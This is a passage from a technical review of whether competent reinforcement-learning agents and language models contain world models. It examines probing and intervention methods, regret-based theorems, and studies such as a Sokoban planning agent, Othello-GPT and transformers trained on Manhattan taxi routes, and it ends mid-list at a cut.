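P-learning also needs accurate Q-values, whereas low regret only requires the agent to rank its actions well. If the robot overestimated the value of turning the bolt at 7, it might still choose the same action, but the recovered probability would be 0.5. Training pushes Q-values towards agreement with the Bellman equation in the real environment, so an accurate recovered model may be a result of this training rather than a requirement of competence.

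With four goals and a continuous state space, it is unclear how much of the arm's model came from the agent. When the Q-values don't fully determine the transition probabilities, the result of P-learning depends on its initial guess, at least in the tabular case the researchers analyse. Applying the method to an untrained agent's Q-values would help show how much the fitting procedure contributes.

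### The agent's beliefs and the true probabilities

Richens and colleagues designed their algorithms to recover the environment's true dynamics, not any model the agent may use to choose its actions. The two can differ. With the bolt that loosens 30% of the time, a robot that switches at k = 2 might believe the rate is 20% and plan perfectly from that belief, or it might know the correct rate and make one mistake in planning. Algorithm 1 gives 0.15 in both cases.

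Choices on other goals could help to distinguish them. Suppose the robot must either loosen the bolt in a single turn or use another method that it knows works 25% of the time. It should use the other method if it believes the bolt loosens 20% of the time, and turn the bolt if it believes 30%. More generally, a tester can recover the model from the agent's choices on one set of goals and use it to predict the agent's choices on another. Accurate predictions would show that the same information guides the agent on both sets, though not how the agent stores it.

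The algorithms can also miss knowledge that an agent has. Suppose a robot knows the 30% figure exactly but plans only one attempt ahead. It expects the next turn of the bolt to fail, so it always presses the button for few successes, whatever the threshold. Algorithm 1 would then give the bolt a zero probability of loosening. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that their method isn't guaranteed to recover what a poor planner knows, and that probing the network's activations might work where their method fails.

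## Probing the internal state of reinforcement-learning agents

A tester with access to the network can look for knowledge that isn't evident from the agent's choices by training a probe on the network's activations, then changing those activations to see whether the agent's behaviour changes accordingly. The main danger is a false positive, because probes can easily find information that the network never uses or that the probe itself computed from the activations.

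### Choosing what to look for

A probe might decode from a robot's activations that a bolt is stuck, which is a representation of the current state. Another probe might decode that the robot is about to turn the bolt, which is part of a plan. A transition model would have to include the chance that turning the bolt loosens it, even when the robot is going to do something else, so neither of these representations is a transition model.

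To test for the bolt's chance of loosening, the tester can do the following:

1. Take the quantity and the tolerance from the theorem, and build environments in which the quantity varies. If every bolt loosened 30% of the time, a probe could score perfectly by always answering 30%.
2. Run the agent and record its activations along with the true value. Keep some environments out of the probe's training data, so that the probe can't succeed by recognising workshops it has already seen.
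3. Train a simple probe, such as a linear one, on each layer.
4. Train the same probe on an untrained copy of the network, on the raw input, and on the real activations with the labels shuffled.
5. Change the activations in the direction the probe found, and check whether the behaviour changes as the new value predicts.

Random weights scramble the input without destroying it, so a probe may be able to read the quantity from the untrained copy. If it does so equally well there, training did not put the quantity in the network. Probing the raw input shows how much the probe can calculate without the network. In a test of memory, this control should include the whole history, since a network that only stored its last 200 observations would contain everything in them, including how often the bolt came loose. Shuffled labels show how much the probe can memorise, since a linear classifier that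 reads 64 activations can usually fit any labelling of 65 examples.

Even with these controls, Richens and colleagues note that a trained probe leaves it unclear whether the model is in the agent, in the probe, or in the two together. Intervening on the agent's internal state helps because the probe plays no part in the agent's behaviour. Suppose the robot faces the 30% bolt and must press green to bet on at most three successes in ten attempts, or red to bet on more than three. It should press green. If the tester changes the represented chance to 70%, the robot should press red. It should also prefer a single turn of the bolt to another method that works half the time, and it should still be able to find the engineer. As a control, the tester can add a random vector of the same size as the original change to see how often disruption alone has these effects.

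### Whether interventions assume their own conclusion

Richens and colleagues warn in a footnote that this last step risks circular reasoning. They argue that requiring an agent to adapt its behaviour consistently when someone edits its world model amounts to assuming that the agent has low regret under interventions. Richens and Everitt had already proved that an agent with low regret under enough interventions has a causal model, so the tester would be assuming what the test was meant to find.

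The warning applies to a tester who assumes that the robot acts sensibly on its beliefs and then edits activations until it presses the other button, because that tester can always describe the edit as a changed belief. It applies much less to an experiment that tests consistency by specifying in advance which button the robot will press after the edit, since the robot may press the wrong one. Even then, a few successful edits are far from enough to establish Richens and Everitt's premise, which covers every mixture of local interventions on the environment.

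The test can become circular again if, whenever an edit has no effect, the tester decides that the probe found the wrong direction and tries another, because then no result would ever count against the model. The tester should therefore fix the number of layers and directions to try beforehand. Competence also has to be measured on the unedited network, because counting sensible responses to edits as part of the agent's competence would guarantee a link between competence and the model.

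### What low regret requires of memory

For a robot that can't see the whole state, Nayebi calculates how much regret results from merging histories that end in the same observation but call for opposite bets.

Suppose the robot finds the engineer 90% of the time on an ordinary day and 10% of the time on a day when it heard she was off sick. With the same memory on both days, it has to bet the same way on both. It then wins half its bets on average, while the best policy wins 90%, so its average regret is 1 − 0.5/0.9, or 0.44. More generally, suppose the tester draws pairs of histories and bets at random. Let q be the share of draws in which the memory is the same, the correct bets are opposite, and each correct bet wins with probability at least ½ + γ. Then

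average regret ≥ q × 2γ/(1 + 2γ).

For γ = 0.4, an agent with an average regret of 0.05 can merge histories in this way in at most 11% of draws.

Nayebi also shows how to estimate the probability that a probe should look for. A single bet shows only whether the agent treats an outcome as more likely than not. If the agent instead chooses between betting on the outcome and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning, its choices across K different lotteries give an estimate of the probability with a mean squared error of at most 2δ̄ + 1/(4K²). With ten lotteries and an average regret δ̄ of 0.01, the root-mean-square error is at most 0.15. The tester can then check whether a probe reads a similar value from the agent's memory.

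*What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* concerns agents that face several domains and do not know which one they are in. For example, a robot might work in two workshops that look alike inside, except that bolts in one have left-handed threads. A sign at the entrance gives the thread type, but the robot can't see it from the machine where it turns the bolts. If turning a bolt the wrong way significantly hurts performance, a robot that does well in both workshops must still have some information from the sign in its memory when it reaches the machine.

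Theorem 1 makes this precise for a bottleneck, a state that every near-optimal policy reaches at a given time t with probability at least ρ. The two domains must require different actions there, and the right actions must be better than all the others by at least g. The theorem measures the agent's loss ε as a difference in expected reward, with a reward k steps away multiplied by βᵏ for some β below 1. If t is the same in both domains, the total variation distance between the two distributions of memory states is at least

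1 − 2ε/(ρβᵗg).

Total variation distance runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that do not overlap. With ε = 0.05, ρ = 1, t = 10, β = 0.99 and g = 0.5, the distance is at least 0.78. The best possible classifier could then identify the domain from the memory at least 89% of the time.

Both results make weak predictions about real networks, because even an untrained recurrent network usually keeps different histories separate in the theorems' strict sense. A recurrent network stores its memory as a list of real numbers that it updates at every step, and two different histories nearly always leave those numbers at least slightly different. A network can fail a test only if the test requires more than this, such as a separation that a simple probe can detect after training but not before, or one that affects the agent's choices.

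Theorem 2 in the same paper does concern transitions. It uses one-step goals, such as one that gives a reward of 1 if the bolt is loose after the next action. The value of turning the bolt under this goal is the probability that it loosens. If a function of the memory gives all such values to within ε_val after every possible history, then some decoder recovers the transition probabilities from the agent's current state. When the goals cover every distinction of interest exactly, the decoder's error is at most 2ε_val.

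This premise assumes that the memory contains values that are themselves transition probabilities. Low regret alone does not guarantee that, so this is not a competence premise. The theorem also doesn't imply that the decoder is simple, since the proof builds the decoder by assigning to each memory state the transitions of one history that produced that state.

### The ForkWorld experiment

The same researchers tested their predictions in a small maze called ForkWorld. A corridor forks into an upper and a lower arm, each with a goal at its end. The agent sees its position and which goal it has to reach. The two domains are identical except that one swaps the "up" and "down" actions. Reaching the correct goal earns a reward of 1, each move carries a penalty of 0.01, and an episode lasts at most 50 moves.

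The researchers trained six kinds of agent for 5,000 episodes, using eight random seeds for each kind. Four kinds had to discover the domain, and two received it as an input. The researchers then tested whether a linear probe could read the domain from the network's activations at each visit to the fork. They also tested whether a second small network, the decoder, could predict the next cell from the activations and the chosen action.

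| Agent | Success rate | Domain probe, first arrival | Domain probe, later visits | Decoder error at the fork | Error when ignoring the activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Sees its last three observations and the actions between them | 0.88 | 0.48 | 0.97 | 0.33 | 0.47 |
| Recurrent, sees states | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.97 | 0.17 | 0.46 |
| Recurrent, sees states and actions | 0.78 | 0.48 | 1.00 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
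| No memory, told the domain | 1.00 | – | – | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Recurrent, told the domain | 0.78 | – | – | 0.00 | 0.52 |

An agent that commits to either arm succeeds half the time. The memoryless agents did worse because they often dithered at the fork or went back into the corridor until time ran out. Memory clearly helped, but the hidden domain may not explain the recurrent agents' remaining failures, because recurrent agents told the domain also succeeded only 78% of the time. The decoder predicted these agents' moves at the fork perfectly, so they too had predictive information without full competence.

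No agent that has to discover the domain can meet the premise of Theorem 1 in this maze, even though the domain probes appear to confirm the theorem. An agent that knows the domain reaches its goal in six moves. One that doesn't has to guess which way to go at the fork, and a wrong guess adds two moves, which lowers its discounted reward by about 0.038. Even if it chooses at random, it loses an average of about 0.019 in each domain. The theorem applies only if the loss is below about 0.0095 in both.

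Later visits don't help, because the theorem concerns only states that every near-optimal policy reaches, and the best policy for a known domain passes through the fork once. On that visit, the two domains have produced identical histories, so the agent's memory can't distinguish them. The later separation illustrates the idea behind the theorem but isn't an instance of it. The premise of Theorem 2 also fails on that visit, because pressing "up" leads to the upper cell in one domain and the lower cell in the other. If a goal gives a reward of 1 for reaching the upper cell, any single value is wrong by at least 0.5 in one of the domains.

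A small change to the maze would make it a real test. A lamp halfway along the corridor could show red in one domain and green in the other, and be out of sight by the time the agent reaches the fork. An agent with memory could then choose correctly on its first arrival, and the theorem would predict a separation at the fork.

The probe results are also weaker than they look. Movement is deterministic, every episode starts in the same cell, and the researchers recorded the trained agents without random exploration. The 200 episodes for each combination of goal and domain must therefore be identical, leaving only four distinct episodes per network. The held-out data are mostly copies of the training data, and a probe with 64 inputs can fit any labels to a handful of distinct points. Its success on later visits shows that the activations contain some trace of the detour. The agent that sees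 its last three observations can have that trace in its input, and an untrained recurrent network would probably have it as well. Comparison with the memoryless network can't rule out this explanation, because that network can't retain a trace.

The decoder errors need a similar correction. Suppose a network reaches both goals in both domains without wasting moves. For each goal, its first move is right in one domain, where it leaves the fork once, and wrong in the other, where it leaves twice. The decoder can't predict where both first moves lead, because the activations and the action are the same but the next cells differ. It must get one of the three moves wrong, which gives an error of 0.33, the same as for the most successful agent with memory. The recurrent agent's lower error of 0.17 probably means that some of its networks kept returning to the fork, which gave the decoder more easy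 cases.

The decoder's error, averaged over the whole maze, was at most 0.05 for every agent, including the one with no memory. Moves along the corridor have the same result in both domains, so a decoder that can read the agent's position can learn those rules from its own training data. This is the ambiguity Richens and colleagues described, because the activations supply the state and the decoder supplies the transitions.

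### A Sokoban agent that plans

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed study of an agent's internal state. The agent plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which it pushes four boxes onto four targets on an 8-by-8 board. It is a recurrent network with no built-in world model. It has three layers, each storing 32 numbers for every square of the board, and it updates its memory three times before each move.

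For each square, the researchers looked for two concepts, the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square and the direction in which it will next push a box off the square. Each concept has five possible values, the four directions and "never". A linear probe that reads one square's 32 numbers has only 160 parameters, so it has little capacity to compute a route itself.

Accuracy would be misleading because the answer for most squares is "never". If 80% of squares were "never", a probe that always gave that answer would be 80% accurate. The researchers instead used the macro F1 score, which weights the five values equally and would give the same probe only 0.18. Probes on the agent's memory scored far higher than probes on the raw board. The raw-board probe is a rather weak baseline, though, because it receives only one square, or nine in a larger version, while the network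 has combined information from across the board.

The interventions are better evidence. Bush and colleagues designed 25 levels with a short and a long route for walking to the boxes, and another 25 with a short and a long route for pushing a box to a target. They reflected and rotated these levels to expand each set to 200. By default the agent takes the short route. To redirect it, the researchers added the probe's vector for "never" to squares on the short route, and its vector for the appropriate direction to a square at the start of the long route. They counted an attempt as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route.

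| Change | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redirect the agent, probe's vectors | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Redirect the agent, random vectors | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Redirect a box, probe's vectors | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Redirect a box, random vectors | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The probe's vectors did much better than the random ones, especially in the last layer, and the decoded plan changed along with the behaviour. The random vectors still worked surprisingly often, perhaps because any disturbance along the short route can drive the agent off it, and their results varied a great deal from vector to vector. The probe's success is a good answer to the charge of circularity, because the predicted behaviour could have failed to appear, as it usually did with random vectors.

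Bush and colleagues count an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them. The interventions support the claim that the agent acts on its plans. There is also evidence that it forms them. The decoded plans grow step by step, forwards from boxes and backwards from targets, often on several routes at once. When the researchers made the agent wait for five moves before acting, the probes' scores rose over the 15 extra updates. During training, the concepts became readable at about the same time as the agent began to solve more levels when given this extra time. The evidence that it evaluates plans is weaker and consists mainly of examples in which the agent appears to drop a blocked route or assign a box to a different target.

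These results do not establish that the agent has a transition model in Richens and colleagues' sense. The probes decode the agent's planned moves and the resulting box movements, but not what would happen if the agent pushed a box in a direction it does not plan to use. An agent that evaluates alternative routes presumably has some of this information, but a direct test would have to train a probe on the results of all four moves, including rejected ones, and then alter the agent's internal predictions of those results.

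The agent's competence is a separate question. Bush and colleagues cite results in which agents of this type outperform MuZero, which plans with a learned model, but that comparison doesn't bound regret. Sokoban moves have predictable results, so the agent's regret on solvable levels is its failure rate. The agent solves some levels only if it first waits. Since a policy that waits is available to it, its normal policy's regret on those levels is 1. It therefore violates any worst-case limit below 1 over a set that includes them.

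Even a perfect Sokoban player would not meet the premise of Richens and colleagues, because the agent has only one goal and some states are unreachable from others. For example, a box pushed into a corner stays there. The result therefore belongs in the decision table's row for unmet premises. It shows that training without a built-in model can produce an internal plan that guides behaviour, but it can't confirm that competence requires one.

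### The XLand agent's expectations

The XLand agent's network contains a module that predicts a value for the whole goal and for each of its options, so Stooke and colleagues could observe these predictions without training a probe. In the episode where the agent took its black pyramid to a yellow sphere instead of the orange floor, the predicted value of the sphere option rose sharply when the sphere came into view, about 2.5 seconds in. The predicted value of the whole goal then followed that option instead of the floor option.

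The researchers also used a Kohonen network, which places similar patterns of activity close together on a map. They labelled regions that were active when the agent expected reward, when it was in a rewarding state, when several conditions of its goal were unmet, and early in an episode. The agent doesn't observe its reward, so it has to infer whether it is in a rewarding state from what it sees.

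Their case studies show why such labels need checking against behaviour. In one puzzle, the agent had to put a purple cube near both a black and a yellow one while keeping those two apart. It rearranged the cubes for most of a minute and stopped once they were correctly arranged, but its predicted value and internal activity still didn't resemble the pattern the researchers associate with a "content" agent. It may have recognised the solution in a way the map didn't capture, or it may have stopped for another reason.

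These patterns concern the agent's current situation and the reward it expects. When a thrown slab happened to form a ramp to a target, the predicted value rose. This shows that the network rated the new state as promising, but not that it could have predicted where the slab would land.

### Value functions in place of transition models

A value function predicts future reward, so it might seem to require a world model. Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026) argue in *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* that a value function contains an implicit one. They used PPO to train an agent to play Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of Minecraft. PPO trains a critic to estimate the value of each situation and uses those estimates to improve the policy.

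The researchers edited the critic's input rather than the activations. They might remove a diamond from view or an iron pickaxe from the agent's inventory, then check whether the estimated values followed the order that the game's rules imply. The last column gives the share of correct orderings that random values would produce.

| Expected ordering | Situations tested | Correct | Random values |
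|---|---|---|---|
| A diamond with an iron pickaxe is worth more than either alone or neither | 3,483 | 95.6% | 25% |
| Iron with a stone pickaxe is worth more than either alone or neither | 6,567 | 87.7% | 25% |
| A ripe plant is worth more than an unripe one | 1,883 | 99.3% | 50% |
| Visible water adds most value when health and water are low | 9,473 | 82.3% | 23% |
| A visible cow adds most value when health and food are low | 9,692 | 83.2% | 23% |

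A critic could get the diamond ordering right in every case without learning the rule about pickaxes, simply by adding 0.6 for any diamond and 0.1 for any pickaxe. The better test is whether a pickaxe adds more value when a diamond is present than when it is absent. Naderi and colleagues have some indirect evidence of such an interaction. Giving an agent the inventory from late in an episode usually lowered the estimated value, apparently because the critic uses the inventory to estimate how many rewards remain. If a pickaxe normally lowers the value but raises it beside a diamond, that would suggest a real interaction.

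Even then, the critic would encode when a diamond is worth having, but not what the next state will be. It could assign a high value to a ripe plant without predicting what happens to the plant after the agent eats it. The work on recovering models from Q-values showed that values for a single goal generally fit many transition models. The theorems also concern the policy, and the critic does not choose actions after training. Showing that the policy uses the same information would require intervening on its activations.

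The Crafter agent also has obvious shortfalls, at least if the goal is to collect diamonds. It collected a diamond in 35% of 10,000 episodes, and 69% of the episodes ended with it walking into lava. Adding a penalty for death made it collect diamonds significantly more often, so the original policy was not optimal for that goal. The training reward partly explains the lava deaths, because it penalized losing health but not dying in lava, so an agent with nothing left to gain could do better by ending the episode. All the value tests used one training seed, and the diamond test used only moments just before the agent collected its first diamond.

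### Networks trained to predict

Networks trained to predict transitions make a useful comparison, because they certainly do so. In *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, Zhang (2026) probed two such networks, IRIS and DIAMOND, which generate the next frames of the Atari games Breakout and Pong. Zhang used the probes to try to read the positions of the ball and paddle and, in Breakout, the score. Success was measured by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for always guessing the average, and negative for anything worse.

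| Source of the probe's input (Breakout) | Ball, horizontal position | Paddle position | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| IRIS, best layer | 0.85 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| DIAMOND, best layer | 0.81 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Raw pixels | −1.31 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| Untrained network | −1.21 | −1.14 | −1.18 |
| Shuffled labels | −0.51 | −0.53 | −0.52 |

A linear probe can read the paddle's position and the score straight from the raw pixels, so only the ball results provide evidence that the networks extract anything. Without the raw-pixel control, the paddle and score results would look the most impressive. The untrained network is a questionable control. It did very badly on the paddle even though a linear probe can read that position from the pixels, so its failure on the ball is hard to interpret. A simple probe can also miss information. In one of DIAMOND's later layers, a linear probe scored −0.27 for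 the ball's horizontal position and a small neural network scored 0.91.

Zhang then shifted IRIS's activations along the probes' directions and found that larger shifts changed its predictions more, with correlations of at least 0.96. Zhang concludes from this that the network uses the representations. But a larger shift in almost any direction should change the predictions more, and Zhang measured only how much they changed, not whether the predicted ball moved the right way. Bush and colleagues' test in Sokoban was much more demanding because it required the agent to take a specified route and used random vectors as a baseline.

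Both networks predict transitions, but these probes found only information about states. IRIS first compresses each frame into 16 tokens, and a linear probe could already recover the ball's horizontal position at that stage with an R² of 0.83. The part of the network that predicts the next frame raised this to only 0.85. Zhang suggests that this part handles changes over time, which a probe trained on single frames can't fully assess.

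A probe for transitions could test for information that no single frame shows, such as the ball's direction of travel or where the paddle would be after each possible action. IRIS and DIAMOND would make good positive controls.

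## Testing language models for a consistent model of an environment

Language models learn by predicting text, much as IRIS and DIAMOND learn by predicting frames, so researchers have looked for models of an environment in them too. Early tests used probes, while later ones compared a network's answers after different histories or asked it what an action would do. Few of these tests measured regret, and some involved networks that never pursued a goal. A tester therefore has to check whether the system met a competence premise before counting a result for or against the theorems.

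### Othello-GPT

In the board game Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board, and each move flips the opposing discs that it traps in a line. In 2023, Kenneth Li and several co-authors published work on Othello-GPT, a transformer (the type of network behind most language models) that learned to predict legal moves from lists of earlier moves, without being shown a board. Nanda, in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, recounts that the original researchers could read the position of the discs from the network's activations with nonlinear probes, but not with linear ones. When they edited this internal representation of the board, the predicted moves changed to match the edited position.

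Nanda found that linear probes work if they classify pieces as "mine" and "yours" instead of "black" and "white". The network represents the board from the viewpoint of whoever moves next. Anyone who had tried only linear probes for black and white would have wrongly concluded that training had produced no simple representation of the board.

A network can encode the board without using it. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that even a one-layer version of Othello-GPT encodes the board linearly, but only deeper versions use that information to choose moves.

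Later work suggests that Othello-GPT computes its board with a large collection of local rules. One neuron responds when a player has just moved to square A4 and discs already occupy B4 and C4, and it marks B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's. It does not respond to the same pattern elsewhere on the board, and it sometimes fires by mistake, which later layers have to correct. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) finds such neurons by fitting a decision tree of at most four questions about the board to each neuron's activity over 6,000 games. If such a small tree predicts the neuron well, the neuron probably follows a simple rule.

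A collection of local rules can still compute the right board, and Othello-GPT's top choice was illegal only about once in 10,000 moves. The rules are evidence that the model lacks a compact, general procedure for flipping discs, which matters for Wentworth's version of the agent-like structure conjecture. They don't show that the model lacks information about the board.

Othello-GPT's competence is very narrow. It was trained on random legal games and does not play to win. Its only goal, if it has one, is to output a legal move, and it succeeds or fails at that immediately. Richens and colleagues proved that even perfect performance on immediate goals does not constrain an agent's transition probabilities. Othello-GPT shows that a network can learn a model of the board without meeting the robust-competence premise that would guarantee one.

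### Routes through Manhattan

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, argue that producing legal next moves is weak evidence of a world model. Their example is a version of Connect 4 in which players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. A program that picks a column at random uses no information about the board, but if each column holds 1,000 discs, its choice is legal in more than 99% of positions.

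Their alternative applies to environments with finitely many states and predictable transitions. If two states really differ, some sequence of moves must be legal from one and not from the other, though the difference may appear only after many moves. This gives two tests:

- **Compression.** Take two histories that lead to the same state, and check whether the network accepts the same continuations after both.
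- **Distinction.** Take two histories that lead to different states, and find the shortest continuations that are legal after only one of them. Recall is the share of these that the network tells apart. Precision is the share of the network's own distinctions that are correct.

A network "accepts" a continuation if it gives every step a probability above 1%.

The researchers applied the tests to transformers trained on routes between taxi pickup and dropoff points in Manhattan. Each training sequence gave a start, a destination and a list of compass directions. A state consists of the current intersection and the destination, so the map's 4,580 intersections gave about 21 million states. One network was trained on shortest routes, a second on routes that were shortest after random changes to the street lengths ("noisy" routes), and a third on random walks.

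All three networks performed very well on ordinary tests. Between 96% and 99% of their routes were valid, and the first network found the shortest route 97% of the time. A linear probe could identify the current intersection from the activations more than 90% of the time. Vafa and colleagues then introduced detours by replacing some of a network's turns with randomly chosen legal ones. The destination always remained reachable, so the best policy succeeds every time and a network's regret is its failure rate.

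| | Shortest routes | Noisy routes | Random walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compression precision | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Distinction precision | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.99 |
| Distinction recall | 0.20 | 0.24 | 1.00 |
| Success without detours | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Success, detour at 1% of turns | 0.69 | 0.52 | 0.99 |
| Success, detour at 10% of turns | 0.08 | 0.03 | 1.00 |
| Success, detour at 50% of turns | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.97 |

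The network trained on shortest routes was even more fragile than it appears from these figures. Its training routes averaged roughly 38 turns, so with a 1% chance of a detour at each turn, about 68% of such routes would have no detour. The network succeeded on 69%, so a single detour probably caused failure on most of the routes that had one.

To reconstruct the map implied by a network's routes, the researchers wrote a program that placed the real intersections and added streets to fit the network's directions, using true streets whenever it could. From 6,400 routes by the random-walk network, it produced a map with flyovers that don't exist and streets labelled "north-west" that ran east. The network's error rate could not explain these flaws. When the researchers inserted random errors into correct routes at the same rate, the program's map was much closer to the real one.

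The first two networks in this study had inconsistent models, but they were also clearly not competent. They are therefore not evidence that a system can be competent without a world model, although people sometimes cite the study for that claim. Detours don't change the streets or destinations. They only put the driver at intersections it would not have reached by its own choices, and the theorem's premise covers those intersections because Cifuentes states it for every starting state. At a 10% detour rate, the first network has a regret of 0.92, which exceeds even the loose limit of 0.9. In the earlier decision table, this network belongs where the premise is not met and the tester doesn't find the structure, so it doesn't test the theorems' claim.

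Performance without detours doesn't contradict the theorem either. A destination is a single sub-goal, so its depth is one, and Theorem 1 of Richens and colleagues gives no guarantee at that depth. At greater depths, the error bound would be zero, because every transition probability in a street map is 0 or 1. We could then recover the map exactly from the choices of any agent that met the premise with δ below 1. Nobody could test this on these networks, because they can't take an either-or goal as input.

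The random-walk network is a harder case because it handled detours well but treated equivalent histories differently half the time. The compression score is strict, though. A pair of histories that lead to the same state scores zero if the network distinguishes between them on even one continuation. An agent could score zero on a pair because it gives a turn a 1.5% probability after one history and 0.5% after the other, and still choose well. However, the random-walk network still failed in 26% of runs when detours replaced 75% of its turns, so it would not meet a strict limit on regret over that range.

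The random-walk network had the best model of these networks and also coped best with detours. This is what the theorems would lead us to expect, but it also had nearly 40 times as much training data as the first network. Parameter count alone doesn't explain the difference, because the network trained on noisy routes had the same 1.5 billion parameters and did worst under detours. Random walks probably helped mainly because they visit places that efficient routes avoid. Two versions of Othello-GPT support this explanation. The one trained on synthetic games did well on the compression and distinction tests and played almost perfectly after forced moves, while the one trained on championship games did badly on both tests and failed as soon as the researchers forced a move.

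Vafa and colleagues also tested language models on seating puzzles with three people. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues fixed the whole arrangement, but its compression precision was only 0.21. When two sets of clues left the same arrangements open, it often gave different answers about which further clues were possible. The test involves answering questions and doesn't require a series of actions.

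### Orbits without gravity

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) test a network's inductive bias, meaning the assumptions that shape how it learns something new. Their inductive-bias probe trains the network a little further on many small, artificial tasks whose answers depend only on the true state of the environment. If the network has learned to rely on those states, it should treat equivalent states alike when it generalises. Despite its name, the probe tests behaviour after this extra training and doesn't read activations.

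The main test used a transformer with 109 million parameters, trained on 10 million sequences of planetary positions. Its predictions for new solar systems had an R² above 0.9999. The researchers then trained it to predict the gravitational force on each planet. After training on 1% of the true forces in our own solar system, it still predicted the rest poorly. They next trained it on 10,000 solar systems and searched for the formula that best fitted its predictions in each of five samples. Each sample gave a different, meaningless law. In one, the force depended on the cosine of the cosine of a mass and not on distance. A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law every time.

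The comparison was somewhat unfair to the transformer. The force on a planet is proportional to the planet's mass, but a small planet's mass has almost no effect on its orbit, so the mass is hard to infer from positions. This might explain some of the errors across solar systems. It is a weaker explanation for the errors in our own solar system, where the extra training data included the force on each planet.

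The result isn't evidence against the theorems, because the transformer has no goals and takes no actions. It also concerns a different meaning of "world model". A transition model only has to predict a planet's next position, which the transformer does almost perfectly. The force law explains those transitions, and the theorem of Richens and colleagues doesn't guarantee such an explanation.

In Othello, the same method helped to show what networks learn instead. A network trained to output the whole board often put discs in the wrong places but still got the set of legal moves right. Five types of network all tended to generalise alike across different boards with the same legal moves. This fits Nayebi's point about distinctions that an agent's goals never test. The differences between boards with the same legal moves will matter later in the game, but a transformer can postpone working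 them out because it rereads the whole list of moves before each prediction.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, attribute the orbital result to how the transformer received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given every bin its own randomly initialised code, so at the start of training, the codes for neighbouring positions were no more alike than those for distant ones. After training, a linear probe could recover the coordinates from these codes with an R² of only 0.86, and a circular orbit appeared as four fuzzy clouds. A network that can't represent distances accurately is unlikely to discover a law based on them. In small experiments, Liu and colleagues found that doubling the number of bins required about 2.2 times as much data to keep the internal map equally good.

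They solved this by using continuous coordinates, adding noise to the training histories so that small errors didn't accumulate, and varying how much of the past the network received. With a long history, the network fitted an ellipse and continued along it, as Kepler might have. With only the most recent positions, it formed representations of force, as Newton's theory would suggest. The orbits were idealised, around a sun of fixed mass, which made the setting easier than the original one. The reply still shows that the failure was not inevitable for a transformer, and that predicting orbits can lead to quite different internal structures depending on how much history the network receives.

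### A regret limit that an agent may sometimes break

Language models often fail too badly on a few tasks to meet a worst-case premise. *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs*, by Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues including Richens (2026), relaxes the premise in two ways. The agent may exceed the regret limit on some tasks, as long as the probability of doing so on any given task is small. The conclusion also covers only "affordances", actions that reliably have their intended effect in a given state, so the recovered world model is partial. For example, picking up a block is an affordance for a robot arm beside the block, but not for one across the room.

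Write r for the limit on regret, here a difference in success probability, v for the largest probability of breaking it, and N for the number of attempts in a diagnostic goal. For a deterministic agent with v below one half, the theorem states that

P( |P̂ − P| ≥ φ + ε ) ≤ ρ^(Nε) / (1 − ρ),

where φ = ½√((1 + r)/(N(1 − r))), ρ = 2√(v(1 − v)) and ε is any positive margin. The first term, φ, is the error we would expect from an agent that always respected the limit. The margin ε allows for the violations.

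The proof's method, like the full sweep described earlier, queries the agent at every threshold, then finds the single switching point that best fits all its choices. With 50 attempts, r = 0.1 and v = 0.05, φ is about 0.08, and the chance of an error above 0.18 is at most about 3%. A cautious tester would double this probability, because the proof bounds overestimates and underestimates separately. The guarantee weakens quickly as violations become more common. At v = 0.2, the formula gives a 95% confidence bound on the error of 0.49 for 50 attempts, which is almost useless, and 0.07 for 500.

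The proof also assumes that violations on different tasks are independent, which is doubtful for any agent whose mistakes come from false beliefs. For example, the maintenance robot treats a 60% bolt as a 50% one. With 50 attempts, it presses the wrong button at all five thresholds from 25 to 29, and each mistake lowers its probability of success by more than 0.1. If violations were independent and each had a 10% chance of occurring, all five would occur together once in 100,000 cases. Real violations come in clusters, and a cluster can move the estimated switching point in a way that isolated violations can't. To use this theorem, a tester would have to check both how common violations are and how they are distributed across neighbouring thresholds.

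Khetarpal and colleagues then ran experiments with a language model and a simulated robot that had to move coloured blocks close together. The language model acted as a simulator, predicting the next arrangement from a description of the table, an action and four examples. A separate search program used these predictions to choose actions. The program searched over every action in the "full" version, and over only those the language model had first labelled as possible in the "partial" version.

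| Blocks | Measure | Full model | Partial model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Steps to finish | More than 10 (never finished) | 5 |
| 3 | Calls to the language model | 40 | 43 |
| 5 | Average reward when acting | 0.79 | 1.56 |
| 7 | Average reward when acting | −0.84 | 0.21 |

Restricting the search clearly helped, although it didn't reduce the language model's work, and each result is an average over only four runs. With a perfect list of possible actions for three blocks, the robot needed two steps and 16 calls. The experiments don't test the theorem, because nobody measured an agent's regret or recovered a model from its choices. The language model produced its predictions on request, and the search program did the planning. The prompt also supplied part of the answer by stating, for example, that a block can move only if nothing is on top of it.

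### Exploring first and answering later

Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries*, wanted questions that an agent could not answer just by repeating what had earned rewards before. Their benchmark, AutumnBench, has 43 small grid worlds, of which 17 involve chance. An agent first explores a world with no reward and may reset it as often as it likes. It then faces one of three tests:

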